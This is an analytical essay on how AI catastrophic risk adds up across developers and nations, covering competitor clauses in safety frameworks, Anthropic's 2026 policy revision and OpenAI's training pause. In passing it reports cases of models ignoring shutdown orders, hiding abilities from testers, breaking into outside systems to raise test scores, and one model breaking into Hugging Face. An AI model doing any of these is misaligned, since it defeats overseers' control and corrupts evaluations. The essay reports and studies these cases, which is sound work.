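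The sum rule, which adds up the developers' individual risks, suits mass fraud as long as fraudsters stick with whichever model they already use. Suppose four developers' safeguards each block 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a fifth's block only 50 per cent. If each developer receives 100 such requests, 54 of the 500 get through, and any developer that improves its safeguards reduces the total.

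Biological weapons are closer to the weakest-link rule. Someone who needs help from only one capable model and can try all five will soon settle on the fifth, so the effective protection is 50 per cent. Raising the other four models' protection to 99.9 per cent would make no difference to this person. Only models capable enough to help count as links, so a poorly guarded model that is too weak to help does no harm on its own. Fraud can also shift to the weakest-link rule, as with the criminals who switched to Company B's model when Company A delayed its release.

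The best-shot rule fits flaws in widely used software. If one developer's model finds such a flaw and the software's maintainers fix it before attackers exploit it, everyone who installs the fix is protected from it, including the customers of developers that never looked for the flaw. A second developer that finds the same flaw adds no further protection.

These rules also affect how hard people try. Under the weakest-link rule, someone who slacks lowers the total, and nobody else can make up for it. Under the best-shot rule, people are tempted to wait for someone else to do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, therefore expected the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot, and their experiments strongly confirmed this.

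This suggests that AI companies will do too little defensive research when others could do it for them, which seems plausible. It also suggests that weakest-link problems will largely be solved without intervention, which is much harder to believe. Participants in a public-goods experiment share in whatever they provide, so anyone who lets the total drop loses too. But a developer with poor safeguards against weapons would bear only a tiny part of the harm from an attack, and it saves money by not improving them.

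### The unilateralist's curse

The risk that someone publishes a harmful model grows with the number of developers, even if all of them care only about the public interest. Suppose five such developers have the same kind of model and are deciding whether to publish its weights, which would let anyone run it. Each will publish if it estimates that the benefits exceed the harm. Publication would do more harm than good, but each developer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. One mistake is enough to make the weights permanently available. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With twenty developers, it is 88 per cent.

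Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when each member of a well-meaning group can act alone on personal judgement, the group acts more often than it should. They named this effect the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, relates it to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may well have paid too much because every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

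Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. One way to apply it is a majority vote. At least three of the five developers would then have to make the same mistake, which reduces the chance of a harmful publication from 41 per cent to 0.9 per cent. However, requiring all five to agree could block a beneficial publication. If each developer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the group has a 41 per cent chance of blocking it.

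How often the unusual actor is right therefore matters a great deal. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that such actors are usually right, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Another reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the curse mainly affects people who don't know about it. A developer that notices four equally well-informed rivals holding back has a reason to doubt its own estimate before it publishes anything.

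The 41 per cent figure also depends on the five developers erring independently. If they all rely on the same outside laboratory's tests, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of a harmful publication falls towards 10 per cent. The objection from history is weakest for decisions that nobody can undo. After a mistake, a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall published weights.

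### Several reactors on one site

Nuclear regulators have dealt with a version of the aggregation problem for decades. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was drafting goals in the early 1980s for how much risk a nuclear plant may pose, it first proposed to set them for each site. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Background on Multiunit Risk*, some commenters objected that this would be stricter on plants that shared a site. The commission switched to goals for each reactor, so people living near three reactors could face three times the risk allowed for people living near one. It also dropped a plan to study how an accident at one reactor might affect the reactor next door, judging that the study would do little for safety. As a result, no rule gave anyone a reason to estimate a site's total risk.

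In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused core damage (serious damage to the nuclear fuel) in three reactors at the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan. Whether this counts as one accident or three depends on the unit of analysis. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the NRC by Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), reviews one estimate based on six core-damage accidents in 15,400 reactor-years worldwide, or about 4 per 10,000 reactor-years. That estimate counts Fukushima as three accidents. Counting it as one would leave four, or 2.6 per 10,000. The higher figure describes how often a reactor fails, but the lower one is a better guide to how often the world faces a nuclear emergency.

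Siu and colleagues prefer estimates built up from the design of each plant. For US reactors, these average about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor per year, or one accident in 20,000 years of operation. Summed over the US fleet, the chance of an accident is about 5 × 10⁻³, or one in 200, each year and 5 per cent over ten years if nothing changes. (Adding is accurate enough when the chances are this small.) Figures from the mid-1990s would have given 10 per cent over ten years, and the lower figure reflects both safer plants and better models.

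The NRC has since calculated how accidents at neighbouring reactors overlap. Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, report results for a site with two nearly identical reactors:

| Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Core damage at a given reactor | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 8,000) |
| Core damage at both, if they were independent | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ (1 in 64 million) |
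| Core damage at both, as calculated | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 77,000) |

An accident at both reactors is about 800 times more likely than it would be if the reactors failed independently. The chance of at least one accident on the site is slightly lower than the sum of the two reactors' risks, 2.37 × 10⁻⁴ rather than 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, because the sum counts double accidents twice. Earthquakes account for 53 per cent of double accidents, and in the strongest earthquakes both modelled reactors fail whenever one does. Cooper and Kuritzky made cautious assumptions about how closely failures are linked, so the real overlap may be smaller. Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025) also warn in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, the draft report behind these results, that the results describe the plant as it was in 2012.

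The nuclear case shows that a regulator can measure dependence if it tries, but AI regulators couldn't simply copy the calculation. Engineers know roughly how often a pump fails and how much shaking a wall can take, but their estimates of core damage are still typically uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Nobody has comparable failure rates for AI safeguards. AI regulators would also have to account for attackers, who, unlike earthquakes, look for the weakest target. And most of the links that Cooper and Kuritzky studied come from two reactors being side by side, while AI models on different continents can share a flaw.

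### Banks before and after 2008

Bank regulators also committed the fallacy of composition. According to the World Economic Forum's *How can we control systemic risk?* (2015), before the 2008 financial crisis they concentrated on keeping each institution sound and tended to neglect the system, assuming that safe parts make a safe whole.

A bank has $100 of assets, financed with $90 of debt and $10 of its own capital. The rules require capital of at least 10 per cent of assets. If its assets lose 2 per cent of their value, it has $98 of assets and $8 of capital, which is enough to support only $80 of assets. It has to sell $18 worth and pay down its debt. This is prudent for one bank, but if every bank holds similar assets and sells on the same day, prices fall further, capital shrinks again and all of them have to sell more. VoxEU's *Macro micro conflict* describes this spiral and adds that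 it gets worse when every bank follows the same rules.

After the crisis, regulators added "macroprudential" tools, meant to protect the financial system as a whole. These included stress tests, extra capital buffers and requirements to hold assets that are easy to sell. Kress and Zhang (2024), in *The Macroprudential Myth*, doubt that the approach changed as much as regulators say. Paul Tucker (2015), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Microprudential versus Macroprudential Supervision* that supervising single banks was never a well-defined task on its own, and makes sense only as part of a regime for the stability of the whole system.

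AI developers are connected differently from banks. Banks owe one another money and hold the same assets, and supervisors can see much of this in their accounts. Developers' accounts don't show whether the same attack would work on their models. A central bank can also stop a panic by lending to sound banks until it passes, but nothing similar is possible once thieves have published a model's weights. The warning about uniform rules still applies to AI developers. If regulators required every developer to use the same type of filter, they would improve protection at the least protected developers, but an attacker who found a way past one filter might then get past them all.

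## Judging a developer's risk against its competitors

When a competitor already sells a dangerous model, a company may ask whether holding back its own would protect anybody. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of shutting down a city's water supply without modern AI, a 9 per cent chance with the best model on sale, and a 10 per cent chance with a model that Company A is about to release. The absolute risk after the release is 10 per cent. The marginal risk is the increase the new model causes over a stated baseline. It is 9 percentage points if the baseline is a world without modern AI, but only 1 point if the baseline includes the models already on sale. Both figures are correct, but a company eager to release its model will prefer the smaller one.

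*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and leave little data. Besides a competitor, the baseline could be human performance, a company's own previous model, or the world at a fixed date. Anthropic and OpenAI use the last of these for some of their biological thresholds. Using a competitor as the baseline is unusual outside AI. An airline, for example, would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had a worse safety record. European transport rules do, however, require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

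### Small marginal risks, large totals

If three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. If one developer stops, the chance is still 1 − 0.2², or 96 per cent, so each can truthfully say that stopping would lower the total risk by only 3.2 points. But if all three stopped, it would fall by 99.2 points. The three individual reductions add up to only 9.6 points, so assessing the developers one at a time in this way misses most of the risk.

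In general, when failures are independent, developer i adds

pᵢ × ∏(1 − pⱼ), taken over all the other developers j

because its failure changes the outcome only if everyone else avoids one. This also shows how rarely the excuse works for accidents. If five developers each have a 1 per cent chance of failure, removing one lowers the total by 0.96 points, which is nearly its whole risk. "The others are dangerous anyway" is a good argument about independent accidents only when the others are already close to certain to cause a disaster. It is a much better argument about an attacker who needs just one model and can choose among them.

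A baseline made up of rivals' models also shifts as new models come out. Suppose companies may release any model whose risk is at most one percentage point above that of the riskiest model available, and that the riskiest model today has a risk of 1 per cent. One company releases a model at 2 per cent, a competitor follows at 3 per cent, and after ten such releases the riskiest model is at 11 per cent, even though every release obeyed the rule. If the baseline had stayed at 1 per cent, the second release would have broken the rule.

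Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". The decline can also be sudden if one company abandons its safeguards and the rest follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. A fixed baseline prevents both kinds of decline, but over the years it becomes less useful for judging whether withholding a model would still stop anyone.

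### Competitor clauses from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, contained a narrow exception that allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help in defence. The company would do so only in consultation with government authorities.

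Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. This did not require an emergency or a bad actor. The rationale was that Anthropic would add only a small amount to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

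OpenAI had no such clause in 2023 and added one in April 2025. It first has to confirm rigorously that another developer has a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards on four conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it acknowledges the change publicly;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's;
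- it shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, but this means the least careful company sets the minimum. The main limit on how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards is therefore the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In September, in version 3.0 of its framework, it replaced that line with the claim that certain mitigations would reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". This is right about attackers who can switch to the weakest model, but wrong about independent accidents, because one developer's precautions lower the total risk of those whatever the others do.

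Meta went furthest in its February 2025 framework, which treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would be critical. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the test in practice. Of the 13 organisations that had published frameworks by October 2025, they count only Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as having frameworks that at least imply comparisons with competitors. The European Union's Code of Practice seems to permit comparisons with openly available models for security measures, but it is unclear whether it allows comparisons for other safeguards.

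To use one of these clauses honestly, a company would have to establish that its rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would add little to the total risk. Each of these is hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models.

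Safeguards are just as hard to judge from outside. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people used. A competitor comparing safeguards during those eleven months could not have known this.

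Williams and colleagues argue that the total risk stays the same only under conditions that often fail. For misuse, attackers must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. For accidents, the number of people exposed matters. If a chatbot worsens some users' mental illness, a second chatbot with the same fault will harm its own users too, adding to the total.

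### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

In Anthropic's 2024 policy, the competitor clause was an exception in a footnote. The main text described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks acceptable, which implied that Anthropic would pause if necessary. Version 3.0, adopted on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. Society cares about the risk from all developers together. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

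When it announced the new version, Anthropic also admitted that its thresholds had not worked as it had hoped. It had expected crossing one to give it evidence that would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Meanwhile, US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness. The strictest safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND had written that its highest security level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

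The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic expects to meet both standards for weapons of known types. At the threshold for new weapons, however, it does not commit to the stronger security it recommends for the industry. At the threshold for automated AI research, the industry standard is for developers to make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic's own plan is mostly a list of activities, such as ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and the company could complete them all and still be unable to make that argument.

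Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. What changed was the starting point for future ones. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if competitors were careless. It now starts from a lower standard and promises to raise it in certain circumstances, which an appendix to the policy sets out:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Will it delay its own work? |
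|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
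| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automated AI research. None of these promises requires a delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation that prompted the rewrite. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table does not cover.

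The new version also regulates Anthropic's use of marginal risk, which it defines as an argument that the company's own risks are relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic concludes that the absolute risk from the industry's systems is high, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to its competitors, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected the assessment. The report must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also give their approval when the comparison plays a major role.

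No published Risk Report seems to have needed this procedure, though it is unclear whether any has relied on it. A company that thinks the absolute risk is low has no need to point to its competitors, and Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the August report, which discusses both absolute and marginal risk, rates the risk from each threat as low.

The extra analysis and the board's approval therefore depend on ratings that Anthropic gives itself. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report that called the risk from automated research very low, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It criticized, for example, the sample size and the framing of questions in a survey of how people used the models. If a rating is too low, the analysis and approval will come too late or not at all.

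The word "unavoidably" is also questionable, because Anthropic itself creates some of the baseline risk. According to Mowshowitz, the August report acknowledges that Anthropic speeds up other developers. Some train their own models on Claude's answers or use Claude in their research, Anthropic's ideas spread, and its success attracts investment to the field. An analysis that holds competitors fixed would leave out that contribution and then count the stronger competitors as a reason to go ahead.

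### The debate over the change

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the original idea of such policies in 2023, now works at Anthropic and led the work on the new version. He defends the change by arguing that it was never wise to promise to pause unilaterally, and he regrets that the old policy gave such a strong impression of doing so. He says the policies were meant to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to create agreement about the risks, and that a large voluntary pause was never a main goal.

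Karnofsky thinks they succeeded at the first of these when the target was ambitious but achievable. Making it hard to jailbreak models for help with biological weapons required work from many departments with other priorities, and he doubts that Anthropic would have done it without something like the policy. The next level of safeguards, however, required protecting the company's models from state-backed attackers, and he saw no plausible way to do that in the time available without halting development, potentially for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. This gave the staff who assessed risk a bad incentive to avoid concluding that a model had crossed the threshold.

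Karnofsky also rejects the idea that a pause by one company would set an example. He argues that some competitors close to the frontier would see it as an opportunity, and that in the political climate of early 2026 a pause would have made Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist". He accepts that pausing alone could be right in future, but doubts that anybody can specify the circumstances well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

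Some critics had relied on that promise. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Others objected that a commitment doesn't bind a company that can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep. Another critic questioned dividing developers into careful and careless ones. He argued that a developer is careful because of what it does, so one that speeds up to keep pace with a careless competitor is no longer careful.

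Williams and Freund share some of these worries. They think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would show the world that the company took the danger seriously, and a Risk Report justifying a release despite too high a risk would not have the same effect. Other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They add that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability.

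Their overall view nevertheless became more favourable as they studied the policy. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate its contribution to the risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. Their argument is persuasive about Anthropic's honesty but less reassuring about safety, since Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

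A deeper objection is that judging companies by marginal risk excuses conduct they should refuse. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can show that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. By that reasoning no mine is responsible, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. The three developers with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe are in a similar position. Each is right that stopping alone would barely help, but a government that could stop all three would be foolish to accept that defence from any of them.

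The marginal figure is still useful despite this objection. A company deciding alone needs to know what its decision will change, and ignoring competitors can lead to mistakes, such as a delay that sends criminals to a model with weaker safeguards. But the figure is based on the assumption that competitors will carry on whatever the company does. A company that uses the figure to justify a release has to defend that assumption, and its defence is weak if it has not tried to get competitors to stop.

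### OpenAI's training pause

The argument for the change depends on the claim that a developer would lose too much by slowing down while others continue. OpenAI tested part of that claim in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

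Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. During that time it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

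Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. It also reported that OpenAI's framework had committed it to do so once a model reached the Critical level. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's decision with Anthropic's withdrawal of its own commitment.

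It is not clear that OpenAI's competitors waited for it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in mid-August that Anthropic had a stronger internal model it did not plan to release. One analyst told Axios that if Anthropic did not pause as well, it would probably be the first to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. OpenAI nevertheless released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

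A leading developer can therefore stop some of its most important training for two weeks, without an agreement with its competitors, and still release a leading model soon afterwards. This refutes the strongest form of the claim. It also shows that a written commitment can influence what a company does, even if the company had other reasons to act.

OpenAI certainly had other reasons to pause. One of its models had just broken into Hugging Face, and its research systems needed repair regardless of what its competitors were doing. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident, but it later wrote that it had paused certain training after the incident to harden its infrastructure. Because a company that stops to fix its own security gets much of the benefit itself, the pause is weaker evidence of whether a company would let competitors gain on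 it when the benefit went mainly to the public.

The pause was also partial. Smaller-scale training continued, and Astra work that met the new requirements could go ahead. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much the pause set it back. They also cannot tell whether the pause made the world safer, which depends on what competitors did in the meantime. Karnofsky thought Anthropic might need to halt until it could withstand state-backed attackers. Such a halt could last years, and no leading developer has tried a pause nearly that long.

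## Risk analysis at the level of one nation

In an analysis at this level, the unit is the state, and outcomes matter for their effect on its security and prosperity. Other states appear as rivals, partners or part of the background. A government can order every developer on its territory to stop at the same time, so none of them can use a domestic rival as an excuse to continue. But the government may use developers abroad as an excuse not to give the order.

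### The risk of falling behind

Governments treat falling behind their rivals in AI as a danger, whereas a developer's safety framework does not list any customers lost by delaying a model among the harms it aims to prevent. In a 2024 memorandum, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, the Biden administration warned that a government that failed to act with responsible speed risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". The Trump administration went further in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), in which the president calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

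A country can fall behind in AI in several ways. A rival's army may get better cyberweapons, the rival's companies may win markets, or the country may come to rely on models that a foreign government can cut off. These don't always happen together. A country that trains no leading model may still gain more from AI than its neighbours if its businesses adopt the technology quickly.

Counting the risk of falling behind rivals can change whether a safeguard appears to help a country. Suppose a country expects to lose $10 billion a year from accidents and misuse of its own AI, and $4 billion from being behind its rivals. A licensing rule that delays each new model by six months would cut the losses from accidents and misuse to $6 billion. If the delay raises the cost of being behind to $6 billion, the total falls from $14 billion to $12 billion. If it raises that cost to $9 billion, the total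 rises to $15 billion, and the rule appears to make the country worse off. Officials can check an estimate of accidents against past incidents, but to estimate the cost of being behind, they have to guess what foreign developers will do and how quickly a technical lead turns into power. Those guesses can determine whether the rule appears to help.

A country's risk of falling behind depends on what its rivals do. All countries can reduce their accidents at the same time, but they can't all be in the lead. If two rivals each cut three months of testing to get ahead, neither gains on the other, and both have done less testing.

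Politicians apply the same reasoning to domestic laws. *The White House Releases A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Yao and Lin, 2026) quotes David Sacks, who reportedly led the administration's AI policy, as saying that the "patchwork" of rules in 50 states threatened to "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". An analyst in Washington may count a state law as a source of risk even if the state legislature passed it to reduce risk.

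### What four governments count

The US position rests on the Action Plan and on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) In China, the main document on risk is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, issued in September to replace version 2.0. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is addressed to other countries. The UK government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. New Zealand, which has no leading developer, published its first AI strategy in July 2025.

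| Document | Harms it names | Whose losses count | What it assumes of other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Action Plan | Losing the lead, biological threats, security risks from leading models | American workers, companies and national security | China is a rival, and allies are customers |
| White House Accord | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack systems unintentionally | Implicitly, anyone a signatory's model could harm | They have no part in its controls |
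| China's Framework 3.0 | Flawed models, uncontrolled agents, cyberattacks, foreign supply cut-offs | The public, society, the nation and humanity | Most are partners, but some block supplies |
| China's global plan | Safety risks, unequal access, barriers to technology | All countries, especially poorer ones | They are partners, working mainly through the UN |
| UK plan | Missed growth, dependence on AI made elsewhere | British workers, businesses and public services | They compete for talent and investment |
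| New Zealand strategy | Slow adoption, lost productivity | New Zealand's businesses and public | They supply the models |

*White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes a US plan that treats supremacy in the race with China as the foundation of national security. The plan addresses catastrophic risks under headings on biosecurity and on evaluating leading models, but gives less attention to other harms. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, it calls for removing references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the federal guide to managing AI risk, though the guide doesn't specifically mention misinformation. An election can therefore change which harms a nation includes in its risk analysis, even if the technology stays the same.

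The Accord deals directly with the developers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

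The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Although the agreement is national, each company still analyses its own risks. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If they share what they know at these meetings, that could help expose misuse spread across several companies' models.

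TC260 is more explicit about how it wants to balance innovation and safety. It calls promoting AI innovation the "first task", and preventing safety risks the starting point and the goal. The committee sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its use, and wider effects on society, up to AI escaping human control. It warns that models have ignored orders to shut down, hidden their abilities from testers and broken into real outside systems to improve their test scores. It also notes early signs of self-improving AI, and asks whether people will still be able to foresee and control the speed of progress.

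In the same catalogue, the Chinese committee TC260 lists a supply-chain risk alongside flawed chips and faulty software components. It accuses "individual countries" of using export controls to cut others off from chips, software and services. TC260 thus classifies falling behind, or one cause of it, as a safety risk, though Washington regards the same export controls as a safeguard.

How seriously to take this list depends on its intended readers, because a document for domestic officials is better evidence of what a government thinks than a speech to foreigners. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, argue that version 2.0 was meant mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, citing its release during China's annual cybersecurity week among other reasons. Version 3.0 came out at the same annual event, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*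 (2026). The framework isn't law, but a legal scholar interviewed in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) described it as a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to. Sheehan and Singer also point out that fear of politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far, so a risk's inclusion among the nearly thirty in version 2.0 was weak evidence that the government considered it a priority.

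China's global plan calls AI "an international public good" and asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, founded a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, according to People's Daily's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China is the main target of American technology barriers and would itself benefit from fewer of them, so the plan is a poor test of what it would give up for the sake of other countries. The appeal may still be sincere, since many poorer countries also want fewer barriers.

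The UK and New Zealand have less say over how the strongest models are built. In its plan, the UK aims to be an "AI maker, not an AI taker". New Zealand accepts the role of taker in its strategy and concentrates on getting businesses to adopt AI, citing an estimate that generative AI could add NZ$76 billion to the economy by 2038. This is a reasonable use of limited money for a small country, though a government that treats foreign models as a given has little reason to ask how safe their makers are.

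### How a risk register scores a threat

A strategy names dangers without ranking them. Some governments rank them in a national risk register, and the UK's is the public version of a classified assessment. Officials begin with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of an event that is still plausible. They estimate the chance that it will happen within five years, or within two years if it is a deliberate attack, and the damage it would do to people, the economy and essential services, among other things. Each estimate becomes a score from 1 to 5, and the two scores give the threat a place on a grid. The bands in the 2023 edition were roughly these:

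| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Suppose officials score an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a payment network for several days. They put the chance at 2 per cent over two years, which gives a likelihood score of 3, and the cost at £3 billion, which scores 4. A new model then doubles the chance to 4 per cent. The expected loss rises from £60 million to £120 million, but the likelihood score is still 3. If the next model raises the chance to 6 per cent, the likelihood score rises to 4, although this increase is proportionally smaller than the doubling that left the score unchanged.

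The ends of the scale matter more for catastrophes. An engineered disease with a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring gets a 1 for likelihood and a 5 for deaths whether it would kill 2,000 people or 20 million, although the expected number of deaths is 2 in the first case and 20,000 in the second. This makes the wide bands a bad guide to how much to spend on prevention. They are sensible for the register's main purpose, helping emergency planners prepare, because hospitals and councils need much the same plans for many different disasters.

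AI itself has not appeared on this grid. The 2023 register treated it as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time. AI could, for example, spread harmful misinformation or, if the country handled it badly, reduce economic competitiveness. In July 2025, the government moved such risks into a separate analysis of 26 chronic risks.

This is reasonable because AI mostly acts by making other listed threats more likely. But if officials in different ministries score cyberattacks, terrorism and disease separately, they can miss that one new model has made all three more likely in the same month. Analysts face the same problem when they assess reactors separately and overlook the dependence between them.

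The register covers threats from abroad in terms of their effects at home. One entry is a release of radiation from an overseas nuclear site. British officials can estimate how much would drift over the country and plan to monitor food, but they can't order repairs at a foreign reactor, so they have to take its chance of failing as given. The same is true of a model trained in California or Hangzhou. The government can ask hospitals to keep paper records in case a foreign model helps attackers take down their computers. It can reduce the chance that the developer releases the model without adequate safeguards only by persuasion, by treaty or by limiting access to its own market. Because registers are built for planning responses, scoring a risk doesn't naturally lead officials to consider those three options.

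### Powers that only a state has

For threats within its reach, a government can see and do more than any company. If somebody uses two developers' models to plan a weapon, each developer sees only part of the plan, but a government can compel both to hand over their records. It can also require hospitals to report which software they depend on, which would reveal a shared flaw that testing the model could not reveal. Its intelligence agencies may know which groups are looking for weapons, whereas a developer has to guess how many such groups will try its model.

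A national government can also act quickly. Under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, for example, ministers can make emergency regulations at once, though these lapse after seven days without Parliament's approval and after thirty days in any case. A developer can switch off its own model in an emergency, but it has no authority over the electricity grid, the ports or the police.
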